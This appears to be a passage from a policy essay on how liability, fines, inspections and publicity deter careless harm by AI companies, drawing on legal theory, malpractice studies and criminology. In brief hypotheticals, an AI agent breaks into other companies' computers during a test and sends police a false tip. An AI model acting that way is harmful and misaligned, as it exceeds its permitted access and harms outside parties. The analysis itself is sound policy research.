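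Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI companies don't collect all the benefits of what they sell. Suppose our company's product still earns it €1.5 million and does €2 million of harm a year, but is also worth €3 million to people who don't pay for it. Withdrawing the product would now cost society €2.5 million a year, but a strictly liable company would still withdraw it. Strict liability can also affect individual answers. If a developer has to pay whenever someone uses its chatbot's advice on medicine doses to hurt themselves, it has good reason to make the chatbot refuse such questions, including those from the many people who want to take a medicine safely.

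Shavell and Weil would address this by combining strict liability with subsidies for the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because even a heavily subsidised developer would still save money by refusing to answer the question about doses. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to write one that specific. His objection seems right for everyday chatbots. It is weaker for an agent that breaks into other companies' computers during an internal test, because reducing such break-ins deprives far fewer people of anything useful.

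The case for strict liability also depends on what developers know. Choi argues that it gets them to use their superior knowledge only if they have some. If they don't know any affordable way to prevent a harm, strict liability only adds to the cost of releasing the system. He adds that people who think AI isn't ready for release should prefer strict liability for that reason. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) is wary of any special rules for AI and thinks general tort law is adequate.

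Some proposals fall in between. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide, without further proof. *Acting with AI* (2026) would keep strict or product liability when the AI was purely a tool, and in other cases would look at how the person and the system divided the planning. It also argues that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. Changes like these raise q, which would make every existing penalty more effective without changing its size.

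### Dividing the payment between developer and deployer

Often both the developer and the deployer could have prevented a harm, and making one of them pay may leave the other with too little reason to be careful. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. A professional, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a patient. She can ask an AI system which is better. When the system hallucinates, its answer is no better than a coin toss. She can pay to check the answer, which catches a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but she can't see whether it has.

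If the doctor is liable, she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile, because she bears all the consequences. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes nothing to the patient and can't charge more for an improvement that nobody sees. If the developer is liable, it invests until the cost of a little more accuracy equals

chance that the risky option is harmful × harm ÷ 2

The formula has a 2 because a hallucinated answer is right half the time. A larger payment makes the system more accurate. But if the developer expects the doctor to check the answers, the amount is multiplied by 1 − m, where m is the share of hallucinations the checks catch. If checks catch 80 percent, the developer's reason to invest falls by 80 percent, so better human checkers can lead to a less accurate AI system.

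De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the deployer liable can be best only while human checking is essential, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough for people to stop checking. If buyers could see how accurate a system was, making the deployer liable would work well, since developers could then charge for accuracy. These results are purely theoretical. They suggest that a heavier penalty on one party will sometimes make the other careless, and that independent testing of AI systems could partly substitute for a penalty.

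In American courts, juries usually divide the fault between the parties, and Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors often move an AI system's share to the victim or the user. Three participants who read about a leaked manuscript all initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. When they had to reassign the system's 15 points, the first gave them all to the deployer, raising its share to 55 percent. The second divided them roughly in proportion to the other parties' shares, leaving the deployer with 47 percent. The third cut the deployer's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's and the user's.

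If q is 1 and a company pays only its own share of a €100 million loss, the test, which costs €1 million, saves it €1.65 million under the first split, €1.41 million under the second and €0.9 million under the third. A company that expected juries to reason like the third participant would skip the test because it would cost more than it saved.

Most of the shifts were milder, with only 26 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI going beyond a proportional split. About a quarter of the 97 also came from two stories, a faked kidnapping and a weight-loss plan, in which the researchers had given the deployer no part in causing the harm, so leaving the deployer out may be reasonable there.

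In the last phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to who pays, and gave them a calculator that showed the sums. Few changed their findings to get a different result. In this group, 10 of 258 responses crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned other rules. Because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to get the victim paid, the researchers recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Under that rule, the third participant's split could cost the deployer up to €75 million, which is everything except the quarter assigned to the victim. The test would then save €2.25 million, so the company would run it. The rule wouldn't help when participants shift blame only to the victim, as they did in 23 responses.

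### When the payment is too high

Suppose legislators set the payment at €500 million because only one harm in five leads to a payment. New reporting duties then reveal every harm, but nobody lowers the payment. The company would spend up to €15 million a year on testing that prevents €3 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay €10 million a year for the risk that remains after testing, and it might abandon a product worth several times the harm it does. A clear negligence standard limits this overdeterrence, because a company that meets the standard needs no further precautions to avoid liability.

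*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, studies the effects of lawsuits over medical implants. Around 1990, after the maker of a jaw implant that had failed in many patients went bankrupt, patients began suing DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in it. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont largely won in court, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants or restricted their sales. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while patents for the materials did not change significantly, so the implant makers cut back on inventing but their suppliers did not. Patent counts don't measure how many useful implants patients missed out on or how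 many bad ones they avoided. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most suppliers from such suits.

Liability can also encourage innovation. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found that medical device patents fell in response to state laws that limited how much doctors and hospitals had to pay for malpractice. Doctors who face lawsuits want safer equipment, so companies can make money by inventing it. DuPont, however, had earned almost nothing from implants and could leave the market. An AI developer that earns little from medical questions is in a similar position, and the cheapest way to avoid a very large payment may be to stop answering them.

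## Can a threat prevent a lapse that nobody noticed?

Economic models of care assume that people decide how careful to be, but someone who forgets a check hasn't decided to skip it. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether the threat of punishment can influence such a person at all.

### A goad or a guide

Jerome Hall, an American scholar of criminal law, thought a threat could not prevent a lapse that nobody noticed. In *Negligent Behavior Should Be Excluded from Penal Liability* (1963), he wanted to end criminal punishment for negligence. According to the summary in Brady's *Punishment for Negligence* (1972), Hall reasoned that a threat works by giving a would-be offender the chance to consider the penalty he might face, and that a person who hasn't noticed the risk never gets that chance.

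Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, writing with Stephen Morse, also oppose punishing negligence, but mainly because they think nobody deserves punishment for it. They argue in *Negligence* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, that a negligent person isn't culpable because he was unaware of the risk he created. They would punish a manager who released a chatbot after a tester warned him of the danger, but not one who had never thought about it. If they are right, punishing a lapse could be unjust even if it made lapses rarer.

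The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended such punishment with the example of a man who drives with one arm round his girlfriend, gazing at her instead of the road. A court punishes him for careless driving, although he protests that he just didn't think. Hart argued that the next time the man drives, he may remember the punishment and tell himself to watch the road. The memory makes him pay attention rather than weigh the penalty against the pleasure of looking at her, which is why Hart called the threat "more like a goad than a guide". Knowing that courts punish other drivers could have the same effect.

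Hart would still have excused people who couldn't have done better. He wanted courts to ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution, and then whether this particular person, with his own memory and abilities, could have taken it. The answer to both questions is yes for a railway signalman of normal intelligence who goes off to play cards and forgets the 10:15 train, so Hart would not have excused him.

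Hall is right that a threat cannot work at the moment of the lapse, and Hart is right that it can work earlier. But Hart's examples favour his view, because the driver who put his arm round his girlfriend and the signalman who left his post could each have noticed what he was doing and stopped. It is harder to see how a threat would help a driver who has both hands on the wheel, means to watch the road, and fails once to look in the mirror.

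Inadvertent errors are common. *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) cites an estimate that a driver makes 200 observations a mile and one error every two miles, but has a collision only once every 61,000 miles, or about once every 30,000 errors. Drivers already have a strong reason to pay attention because a crash could kill them, so a larger fine may not make them much more careful. Researchers have tried nearly a dozen times to measure whether the prospect of a lawsuit makes drivers safer, and Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the results as mixed.

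### Precautions that someone has to repeat

Grady explains these errors by distinguishing durable precautions from ones that people have to repeat. An airline that installs a radar may not need another for years, but the radar is useless unless the pilot keeps looking at the screen. The designer of a cargo door can think about the latch for months, but an inspector has to remember to check it before every take-off. Over a lifetime of inspections, even a reasonable person may forget once or twice.

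The inspector could have made any one of the checks he missed, so he would fail Hart's second test each time. But hardly anyone could make every check. Grady argues that perfect consistency takes more effort than the individual checks added together, so sensible people accept a low rate of misses. He compares them to tennis champions, who would play too timidly to win if they tried to eliminate every unforced error.

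Courts rarely excuse an unnoticed lapse, even by a careful person. In a 1931 case, an amusement park relied on an employee to brake each roller coaster car before it reached a curve. He failed to brake once, and the car left the track. The court held that this single failure was negligence. According to Grady, courts usually can't tell a careful person's rare slip from one of a careless person's many, so they hold both liable. This gives people a reason to slip less often, but he doesn't think it makes anyone perfect. When a careful person slips anyway, the payment works more like insurance for the victim than a deterrent.

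Safety equipment can create more opportunities for a lapse. Grady points out that a modern airliner has far more gauges to watch than Amelia Earhart's plane did, so although flying is much safer, any crash is more likely to result from someone's slip. Likewise, when a company adds a monitoring dashboard to its AI system, someone has to check it and may forget to.

A threat could still influence the steps people take beforehand to make a lapse less likely, as Cooter and Porat (2014) show in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*. In their example, a driver aims for 65 miles an hour where the limit is 70, drifts up to 73, and has an accident he would have avoided at 70. He can't choose his exact speed at each moment, but he can shift the range it varies within by sleeping well the night before, checking the speedometer more often or aiming lower. Cooter and Porat call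 these steps second-order precaution, and a larger penalty might persuade him to take more of them.

Courts usually consider only how fast a driver was going when he crashed, so he gains little from proving that he had prepared well. Cooter and Porat would sometimes allow a "lapse defence", under which a defendant who proves reasonable preparation owes nothing. This would give people a reason to keep records of their preparation. To use the defence, Baltimore County's schools would have needed the training logs that nobody could produce after police handcuffed Taki Allen. Cooter and Porat are less keen on the defence for activities that can harm other people, such as driving, because it would make those activities cheaper and so more common.

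They also warn that liability for lapses can push people towards options that are more dangerous but harder to get wrong. In their hypothetical example, vaginal delivery harms 1 percent of mothers, and doctors' lapses cause three quarters of those injuries. Caesareans harm 2 percent, and lapses cause a quarter of those injuries. A doctor who switched to caesareans would double the risk to mothers but cut his own chance of liability from 0.75 to 0.5 percent.

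Cooter and Porat think courts find fault more readily when a person lapses than when a well-maintained machine fails. An AI company that feared liability for its human reviewers' lapses might therefore replace them with a software filter that misses more than they do. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because the company would pay for the filter's misses too.

### What a company can buy

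Suppose a reviewer checks an AI system's outputs and misses 1 dangerous output in 100. Doubling the penalty may not improve his record if he is already trying his best. But his employer can hire a second person to check the same outputs. If the second reviewer also misses 1 in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 dangerous output in 10,000.

The size of the penalty can determine whether the company hires a second reviewer. Suppose the system produces 10,000 dangerous outputs a year. One reviewer would miss 100 of them, and two would miss 1. Each miss costs the company an average of $500 in penalties, and a second reviewer costs $80,000 a year. Hiring her would save the company $49,500 in penalties, so it doesn't. If the penalty doubled, she would save it $99,000, and the company would hire her. The first reviewer would still miss 100 outputs a year, but the second would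 catch 99 of them.

For a penalty to make a company add checks on its reviewers' work, the company has to be liable for their mistakes. American employers usually share liability for their employees' carelessness at work. But Choi suggests that AI companies could disclaim responsibility for some workers by classifying them as independent contractors. The penalty might then fall on a reviewer who can do little to prevent the mistake, while the company that could pay for a second check has less reason to do so.

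The calculation also fails if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Both may be looking at the same blurry image, or the second may relax because the first has already approved it. If she misses half of what he missed, together they miss 1 dangerous output in 200, which is 50 times as many as if their mistakes were independent. She would then prevent 50 misses a year instead of 99. Even at the doubled penalty, that would save the company only $50,000, so it wouldn't hire her.

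An AI system's output could itself lead reviewers into the same error. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, built a highly simplified mathematical model of an AI system drafting a legal brief, in which sound analysis comes just before an invented case. They argue that a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may relax just as the invented case appears. They did not test this on lawyers, but if they are right, two people who read the opening closely and skim the rest will both miss the invented case. A different kind of second check would be better, such as software that looks up whether every cited case exists.

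### What malpractice liability does to doctors

Some of the best evidence on whether liability prevents careless harm comes from American medicine. Many states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering. If the prospect of large payments makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a state introduces a cap.

*Malpractice liability and health care quality* (Mello, Frakes and Blumenkranz, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of liability and the quality of care. Outside obstetrics, 15 of the 20 studies of deaths found no link with liability risk, and the other five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. An editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), cautioned that the review had pooled very different measures of risk, including insurance premiums, numbers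 of claims and subtle changes in state law. This could hide a real effect, especially as doctors tend not to know how their state's law has changed.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a more drastic difference in liability. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could. At civilian hospitals, any patient could sue over negligent care. When the military closed a base hospital, many soldiers moved to civilian hospitals and gained the right to sue. Their families moved too but had always had that right, so comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of liability from the effect of changing hospitals. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits reduces spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

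Doctors do seem to respond to liability, but they do so by changing what they order for their patients. Ordering another scan is a deliberate choice, unlike leaving a sponge inside someone. The study may understate what liability can do, however, because military doctors treat soldiers and families together and may have the same habits with both. Families also have to sue the US government, not the doctor, so even the patients who can sue threaten him less than a civilian patient would.

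Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found instead that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted caps on damages. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with states that did not, using injury indicators developed by a federal health agency. Relative to the other states, injuries that often lead to lawsuits increased, such as objects left in the body after surgery, and so did injuries that rarely do, such as infections from catheters. This suggests that hospitals put less effort into safety in general, not only into avoiding the mistakes that patients were likely to sue over.

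The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different outcomes. According to Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, Black's research shows that injuries rise after caps but deaths do not. A study of deaths or readmissions could easily miss this effect, because most hospital lapses don't lead to either.

Differences in the outcomes measured don't fully explain why the findings differ. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) also used indicators of treatment quality, but with a national survey of hospital discharges, and found no deterioration after caps. It did find signs that care improved when states changed the law to expect a higher clinical standard from doctors. Doctors can learn from such a change what to do differently, whereas a cap only changes how much a mistake could cost. Frakes worked on all three of the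 studies that found little or no harm from weaker liability, so they are less independent of one another than they might look.

The most recent review, Courtemanche and Garuccio's *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), covers more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps generally don't make patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in caps, funded the work. The review does establish that caps weaken the threat. In its stronger studies of caps and of tort reform in general, ten results show a fall in malpractice risk, three show no clear change and none shows a rise. But Courtemanche and Garuccio explain that a study may find no effect on patients simply because it is too imprecise to detect one, and that few of these studies deal with a recently discovered bias that can arise when states adopt reforms in different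 years.

Zabinski and Black's result is credible, but it is hard to put much weight on it when so many other studies found no effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that larger malpractice payments have at most a modest effect on careless harm in hospitals. One reason may be that most doctors carry malpractice insurance, so a larger payment costs them little directly. They still suffer the stress and lost time of a lawsuit, even where damages are capped.

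The stress of facing a penalty could make lapses more likely. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 7,164 American surgeons, about a quarter of whom had been involved in a malpractice suit in the previous two years. Those surgeons were more likely to be burned out or depressed. The survey can't show which came first, since an exhausted surgeon may make more of the mistakes that lead to lawsuits. But if lawsuits do wear surgeons down, a threat could help some surgeons concentrate while making it harder for others.

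### An experiment on individuals

In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), W. Jonathan Cardi, Randall Penfield and Albert Yoon gave more than 700 first-year law students a series of short scenarios and asked how likely they would be to do something risky in each. Students received randomly assigned versions that differed only in the legal consequences. The threat of criminal punishment made them much less willing to take the risk, but the threat of having to pay damages had no significant effect.

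Law students answering a questionnaire have no money at stake, and they might not act as they say they would. The scenarios also described the risk to them, so the experiment is more about calculated risks than lapses. If the prospect of paying damages doesn't deter people from taking a risk they have just read about, it seems even less likely to help them notice one they have overlooked. A company with lawyers and a budget for safety might respond very differently.

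### Which AI precautions need constant attention

Most precautions against AI failures have a part that a company can buy once and a part that people have to repeat.

| Precaution | Done once | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Writing the tests and blocking any release that fails them | Updating the tests and investigating failures |
| Access limits | Denying an agent permissions it doesn't need | Deciding on requests for exceptions |
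| Cap on retries | Building the cap into the software | Almost nothing |
| Activity logs | Recording what the system does | Reading the records |
| Human review | Hiring and training reviewers, designing their screens | Checking every output |

A larger penalty is most likely to affect the items in the middle column, because somebody has to decide whether to pay for them. A developer that skips a test suite it knows it needs, to save money, has taken a calculated shortcut.

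Most lapses fall in the right-hand column, where a threat does less, but a company can often redesign the work so that it falls in the left-hand column. An engineer who has to remember to limit an agent's retries will eventually forget, but he doesn't have to remember if the software limits them by default. At Kenwood High School, the software could have put the word "cancelled" across the video as soon as safety staff cancelled the gun alert, and the principal would have seen it while enlarging the image.

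It is hard to make human review less dependent on attention. A company can give reviewers fewer outputs to check or plant errors to keep them alert, but somebody still has to read each output and think about it. When reviewers are already doing their best, a larger penalty will help only if it leads the company to improve their working conditions or add a different kind of check.

Access limits can also prevent harms that nobody has thought of. Tests check for failures that someone has imagined, and reviewers tend to look for errors they know about. But an agent that can't send messages outside the company can't send the police a false tip about a murder, even if nobody foresaw that it might try. If such a limit is easy to impose and the agent doesn't need the access, a developer will find it hard to argue that reasonable care could not have prevented the harm.

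## Does the chance of being caught matter more than the size of the penalty?

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of a penalty deters as much as doubling its size for someone who neither likes nor fears risk. Criminologists have tested this against real crime for more than fifty years, and most now think the chance matters more. Nearly all their evidence is about people who broke the law on purpose. There is less research on companies, but it is more relevant here because it includes unintended harms such as spills and workplace injuries.

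### Patrols and long sentences

The first modern studies compared American states in the 1960s and 1970s. States that sent people to prison for a larger share of crimes had less crime, while the length of time prisoners served made no consistent difference. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* why these comparisons prove little. If a state has 1,000 burglaries a year and imprisons 100 burglars, but the police record only 500 of the burglaries, the crime rate looks half as high and the chance of prison twice as high, so the threat of prison seems to have deterred burglars. Crime also affects punishment, for instance when a crime wave overwhelms the courts and more offenders go unpunished.

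Later researchers looked for better comparisons. Nagin singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing, including one on California's three-strikes law. Under this law, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had been tried for a second but convicted of an offense that didn't count as one. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already spent in prison, but only the people with two strikes faced the very long sentence for another serious conviction. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower.

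Two other studies found no clear effect of harsher punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than under state law. Gun homicides did not fall more than in comparable cities. In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when young people move from juvenile to adult courts and punishment becomes more likely and more severe. They found a drop so small that it could easily have been due to chance.

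The evidence on policing is more consistent. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly assigned some of these hot spots about twice as much patrolling as the others, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. In a later review of nine evaluations of this kind of policing, seven found significant reductions in crime, and there was no sign that offenders had simply moved nearby.

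Three strikes had a larger effect than the patrols, but it required the threat of at least 25 years in prison. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have. Durlauf and Nagin suggest that governments could reduce crime without spending more by moving money from long sentences to policing. Aaron Chalfin and McCrary's review of the economic research, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), similarly found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

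Nagin has since narrowed the claim about certainty, because almost all the evidence concerns the chance of arrest, not of prosecution, conviction or sentencing. Police can also deter without arresting anyone, since a would-be robber who sees an officer on the corner may walk on. Nagin therefore concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime, but that nobody has shown the same for policies that make prison more certain after an arrest. One of his five studies fits this view. Randi Hjalmarsson found that when young men reached the age for adult courts, they thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

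The National Institute of Justice goes too far when it writes that the certainty of being caught deters people, "not the fear of being punished". Being caught deters people only if they expect something unpleasant to follow. In a randomised trial that Nagin cites, some people who had not paid their court fines faced a short but imminent and nearly certain spell in jail. They became much more likely to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells".

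### Why a bigger penalty may add so little

Nagin thinks longer sentences have diminishing returns. A month in jail might deter many people who would steal if there were no punishment, while raising a sentence from ten years to eleven might deter hardly anyone. The trial with unpaid fines and the studies of long sentences are both consistent with this.

Impatience could partly explain why the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. Suppose a thief minds a year in prison 20 percent less for each year that it lies in the future. If his sentence starts today, five years feel as bad to him as about 3.4 years would without that discount, and ten years feel as bad as about 4.5. Doubling the sentence therefore makes the threat only about a third worse, whereas doubling the chance of getting it makes the threat twice as bad.

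People who are caught also suffer losses that no court imposes. Suppose a man would lose his job and some of his friends if he were arrested, which to him would be as bad as losing $90,000. If he also has to pay a $10,000 fine, his total loss is $100,000. Doubling the fine raises that total by only 10 percent, but doubling the chance of arrest doubles his expected loss. Nagin thinks the losses from arrest itself may often be larger than the official penalty.

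Becker's own explanation was that offenders like risk, so the chance of being caught matters more to them than the size of the penalty. These explanations may not apply equally well to companies. A large company probably isn't as impatient as a teenage car thief, but it may have more to lose from bad publicity than from a fine.

### The case for severity

Mendes and McDonald argue in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package* that researchers have underrated severity because they used the wrong statistical methods. The expected penalty is the chance of arrest times the chance of conviction times the length of the sentence, so if any of the three is zero, there is no threat. Many studies instead add up separate effects of arrests, convictions and sentences, which assumes that a longer sentence deters people equally whether or not the police ever catch anyone.

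Mendes and McDonald collected 39 analyses from 33 published studies. Fifteen of the 24 analyses that multiplied the three elements found that longer sentences deterred crime, while almost none of those that added them did. They then reanalysed 1970 data on robbery, burglary and larceny from just over 30 states. When they multiplied the elements, longer sentences were associated with less robbery and burglary, but not less larceny.

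In *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, Mendes argues that the certainty of punishment might appear to matter more than its severity because of how researchers build their models. Mendes quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

Mendes and McDonald are right that a penalty of zero would deter nobody, and Nagin agrees. But legislators usually want to know what would happen if they raised an existing penalty, and that could deter almost nobody else even if the penalty already deters many people.

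The 1970 data can't settle that question, because they have most of the flaws of the early state comparisons. Mendes and McDonald anticipated the problem of miscounted crimes and corrected for the number of offences, and the combined measure still predicted less crime. But the correction cannot show whether punishment reduced crime or crime changed punishment. Long sentences can also reduce burglary simply by keeping burglars locked up. The Richmond study largely avoids the argument over adding and multiplying, because it examined one large increase in severity in a city where the police were already arresting people for gun crimes.

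*Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental enforcement, notes that severity mattered more than probability in laboratory experiments by Anderson and Stafford and by Friesen, the opposite of what the crime data show. Becker's theory predicts this result for people who dislike risk. Certainty may therefore matter more to people who commit burglaries than to people in general, and it is not obvious which group the managers of an AI company resemble.

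### What happens when the offender is a company

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic review of whether the law deters companies. It covered 106 studies, according to its entry in the US Justice Department's library. The review defines corporate crime as any punishable conduct by a company, or by an employee on the company's behalf, from fixing prices to failing to file a report. Nearly half of the results concern environmental violations, 30 percent financial ones and 7 percent workplace safety. Many of these offences do not require intent.

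To combine the studies, the researchers put their results on two common scales. One is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The other is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. On both scales, a positive number means less offending. These are the averages for studies that compared companies with one another at a single time:

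| What the studies measured | Scale | Number of results | Average | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Difference | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
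| Several of these combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy had a large effect on one scale and none on the other. The combined category did best, with a significant effect on both companies and individuals, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Across the review, 16 of 25 averages pointed towards deterrence and four were statistically significant.

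The table's categories don't separate the severity of punishment from its certainty. "Punitive sanctions" includes both the size of fines and the likelihood of prosecution. "Regulatory policy" includes inspections and regulators' budgets and staff, which mostly affect the chance of detection, but it also includes how strict the rules are. A null result for punitive sanctions therefore doesn't show that larger fines fail to deter.

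The two results for regulatory policy may conflict because regulators pay more attention to companies that break the rules. If an agency inspects its worst polluters most often, inspections will be correlated with more pollution even if each one reduces it. Simpson and colleagues suggest another possibility, that heavy regulation makes some companies defiant, though they call this conjecture. They also write in their abstract that regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies, which doesn't match the 0.87 in their results.

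CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, used the review to label corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective". For regulatory policy, it counted only the 18 correlations and left out the eight results with the large positive average. The label is too harsh for evidence this mixed. But weaker studies tended to find stronger deterrence, particularly those that weren't experiments or didn't control for other differences between companies. Better research might therefore find smaller effects than those in the table.

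Two years later, much the same team published a second meta-analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 results from 58 studies. It again found that regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and that this effect was inconsistent. Combined approaches had a consistent effect. The team recommends regular inspections along with some cooperation or education, and thinks a mixture of methods will probably work best.

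The evidence for combining regulatory tools is weaker than it sounds. The 2014 review put a study in the combined category if its researchers had merged several measures into one score, for example by adding up managers' answers about the likelihood of inspection and prosecution. Such a study doesn't compare a regulator that uses several tools with one that uses a single tool. Scores based on several questions also tend to be more accurate than scores based on one, and this alone could produce a slightly higher correlation.

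The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose definition of corporate crime the team used, considers the findings credible. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, thinks more frequent inspections are especially important because they increase the chance of detection. But he objects to the team's call for more consistent measures of corporate crime. He argues that researchers should count deaths, disease and injuries instead, because governments care about those and not about compliance with safety laws for its own sake. This seems right for unintended harm too, since a company can hurt people even when it complies with every rule.

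An evidence map from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation gives a high confidence rating to the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues and a low one to the 2016 paper by Schell-Busey and colleagues. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) describes plans for an update that would add studies from 2012 to 2018 and be ready by August 2021, but the update does not seem to have appeared.

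Some of the same researchers later reviewed 33 studies that followed companies for years (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*). Many companies broke the law occasionally, some did so constantly and others never did. If a fine deters occasional offenders but not constant ones, its average effect across all companies will look weak. According to the review, companies also rarely face criminal penalties, so there is little evidence of what those penalties do.

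### Inspections, press releases and pollution fines

The best evidence comes from individual studies in which the regulator's choice of companies was close to random. California's workplace safety regulator selected some businesses for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar businesses that were eligible but not selected. The inspected businesses had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers found no damage to sales, wages or employment.

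A later trial, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, covered federal inspections of workplaces that typically had two to four times the average injury rate. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three researchers, reported that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent.

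Hardly any employer wants its workers to get hurt, so these results are about unintended harm. But deterrence may not fully explain them. An employer may have fixed a machine because he feared a fine on the next visit, or because the inspector pointed out a danger he had never noticed. The second explanation matters for lapses because it doesn't require anyone to have been thinking about penalties beforehand. The California study also measured outcomes only at the businesses that were inspected, so it doesn't measure general deterrence.

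Publicity can affect companies that no inspector has visited. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began sending press releases about large fines to local newspapers and trade publications. The threshold was $40,000, according to *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health. An employer fined $41,000 therefore got a press release, while one fined $39,000 did not, although the fines were nearly the same. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how a press release affects other facilities. Those facilities complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. JLC's *Study*, a report in a construction magazine, puts the improvement at 73 percent.

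The fine was practically the same on either side of the cutoff, so the difference came from publicity. A press release can remind other employers that inspectors are active, which makes a penalty seem more likely. It also makes the penalty more severe, and Johnson found evidence that employers were trying to avoid expensive reactions from their workers. To that extent, the study shows that a more severe penalty can work if it takes a form companies fear. Publicity may work less well where workers have little power or local news has declined. Johnson suggested to the American Economic Association that social media could fill some of the gap.

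In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills, which have to keep their water pollution below fixed limits. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, and the effect was almost as strong on other mills as on the one fined. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

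About 98 percent of mills were within their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would cut violations from roughly 2 in 100 to fewer than 1. Fines also led mills that were already complying to discharge less. Discharges vary from month to month, so a mill that normally stays far below its limit is less likely to exceed it by accident. In Cooter and Porat's terms, keeping this margin is a second-order precaution against a lapse.

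Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation. A fine on one mill showed the others that the regulator was willing to use its powers, but it didn't raise the legal maximum. In Becker's formula, the mills raised their estimate of p while f stayed the same. The finding is therefore evidence that fines deter, but not that bigger fines deter more. It is also less secure than the inspection results, because states don't fine mills at random and may tighten other parts of enforcement at the same time.

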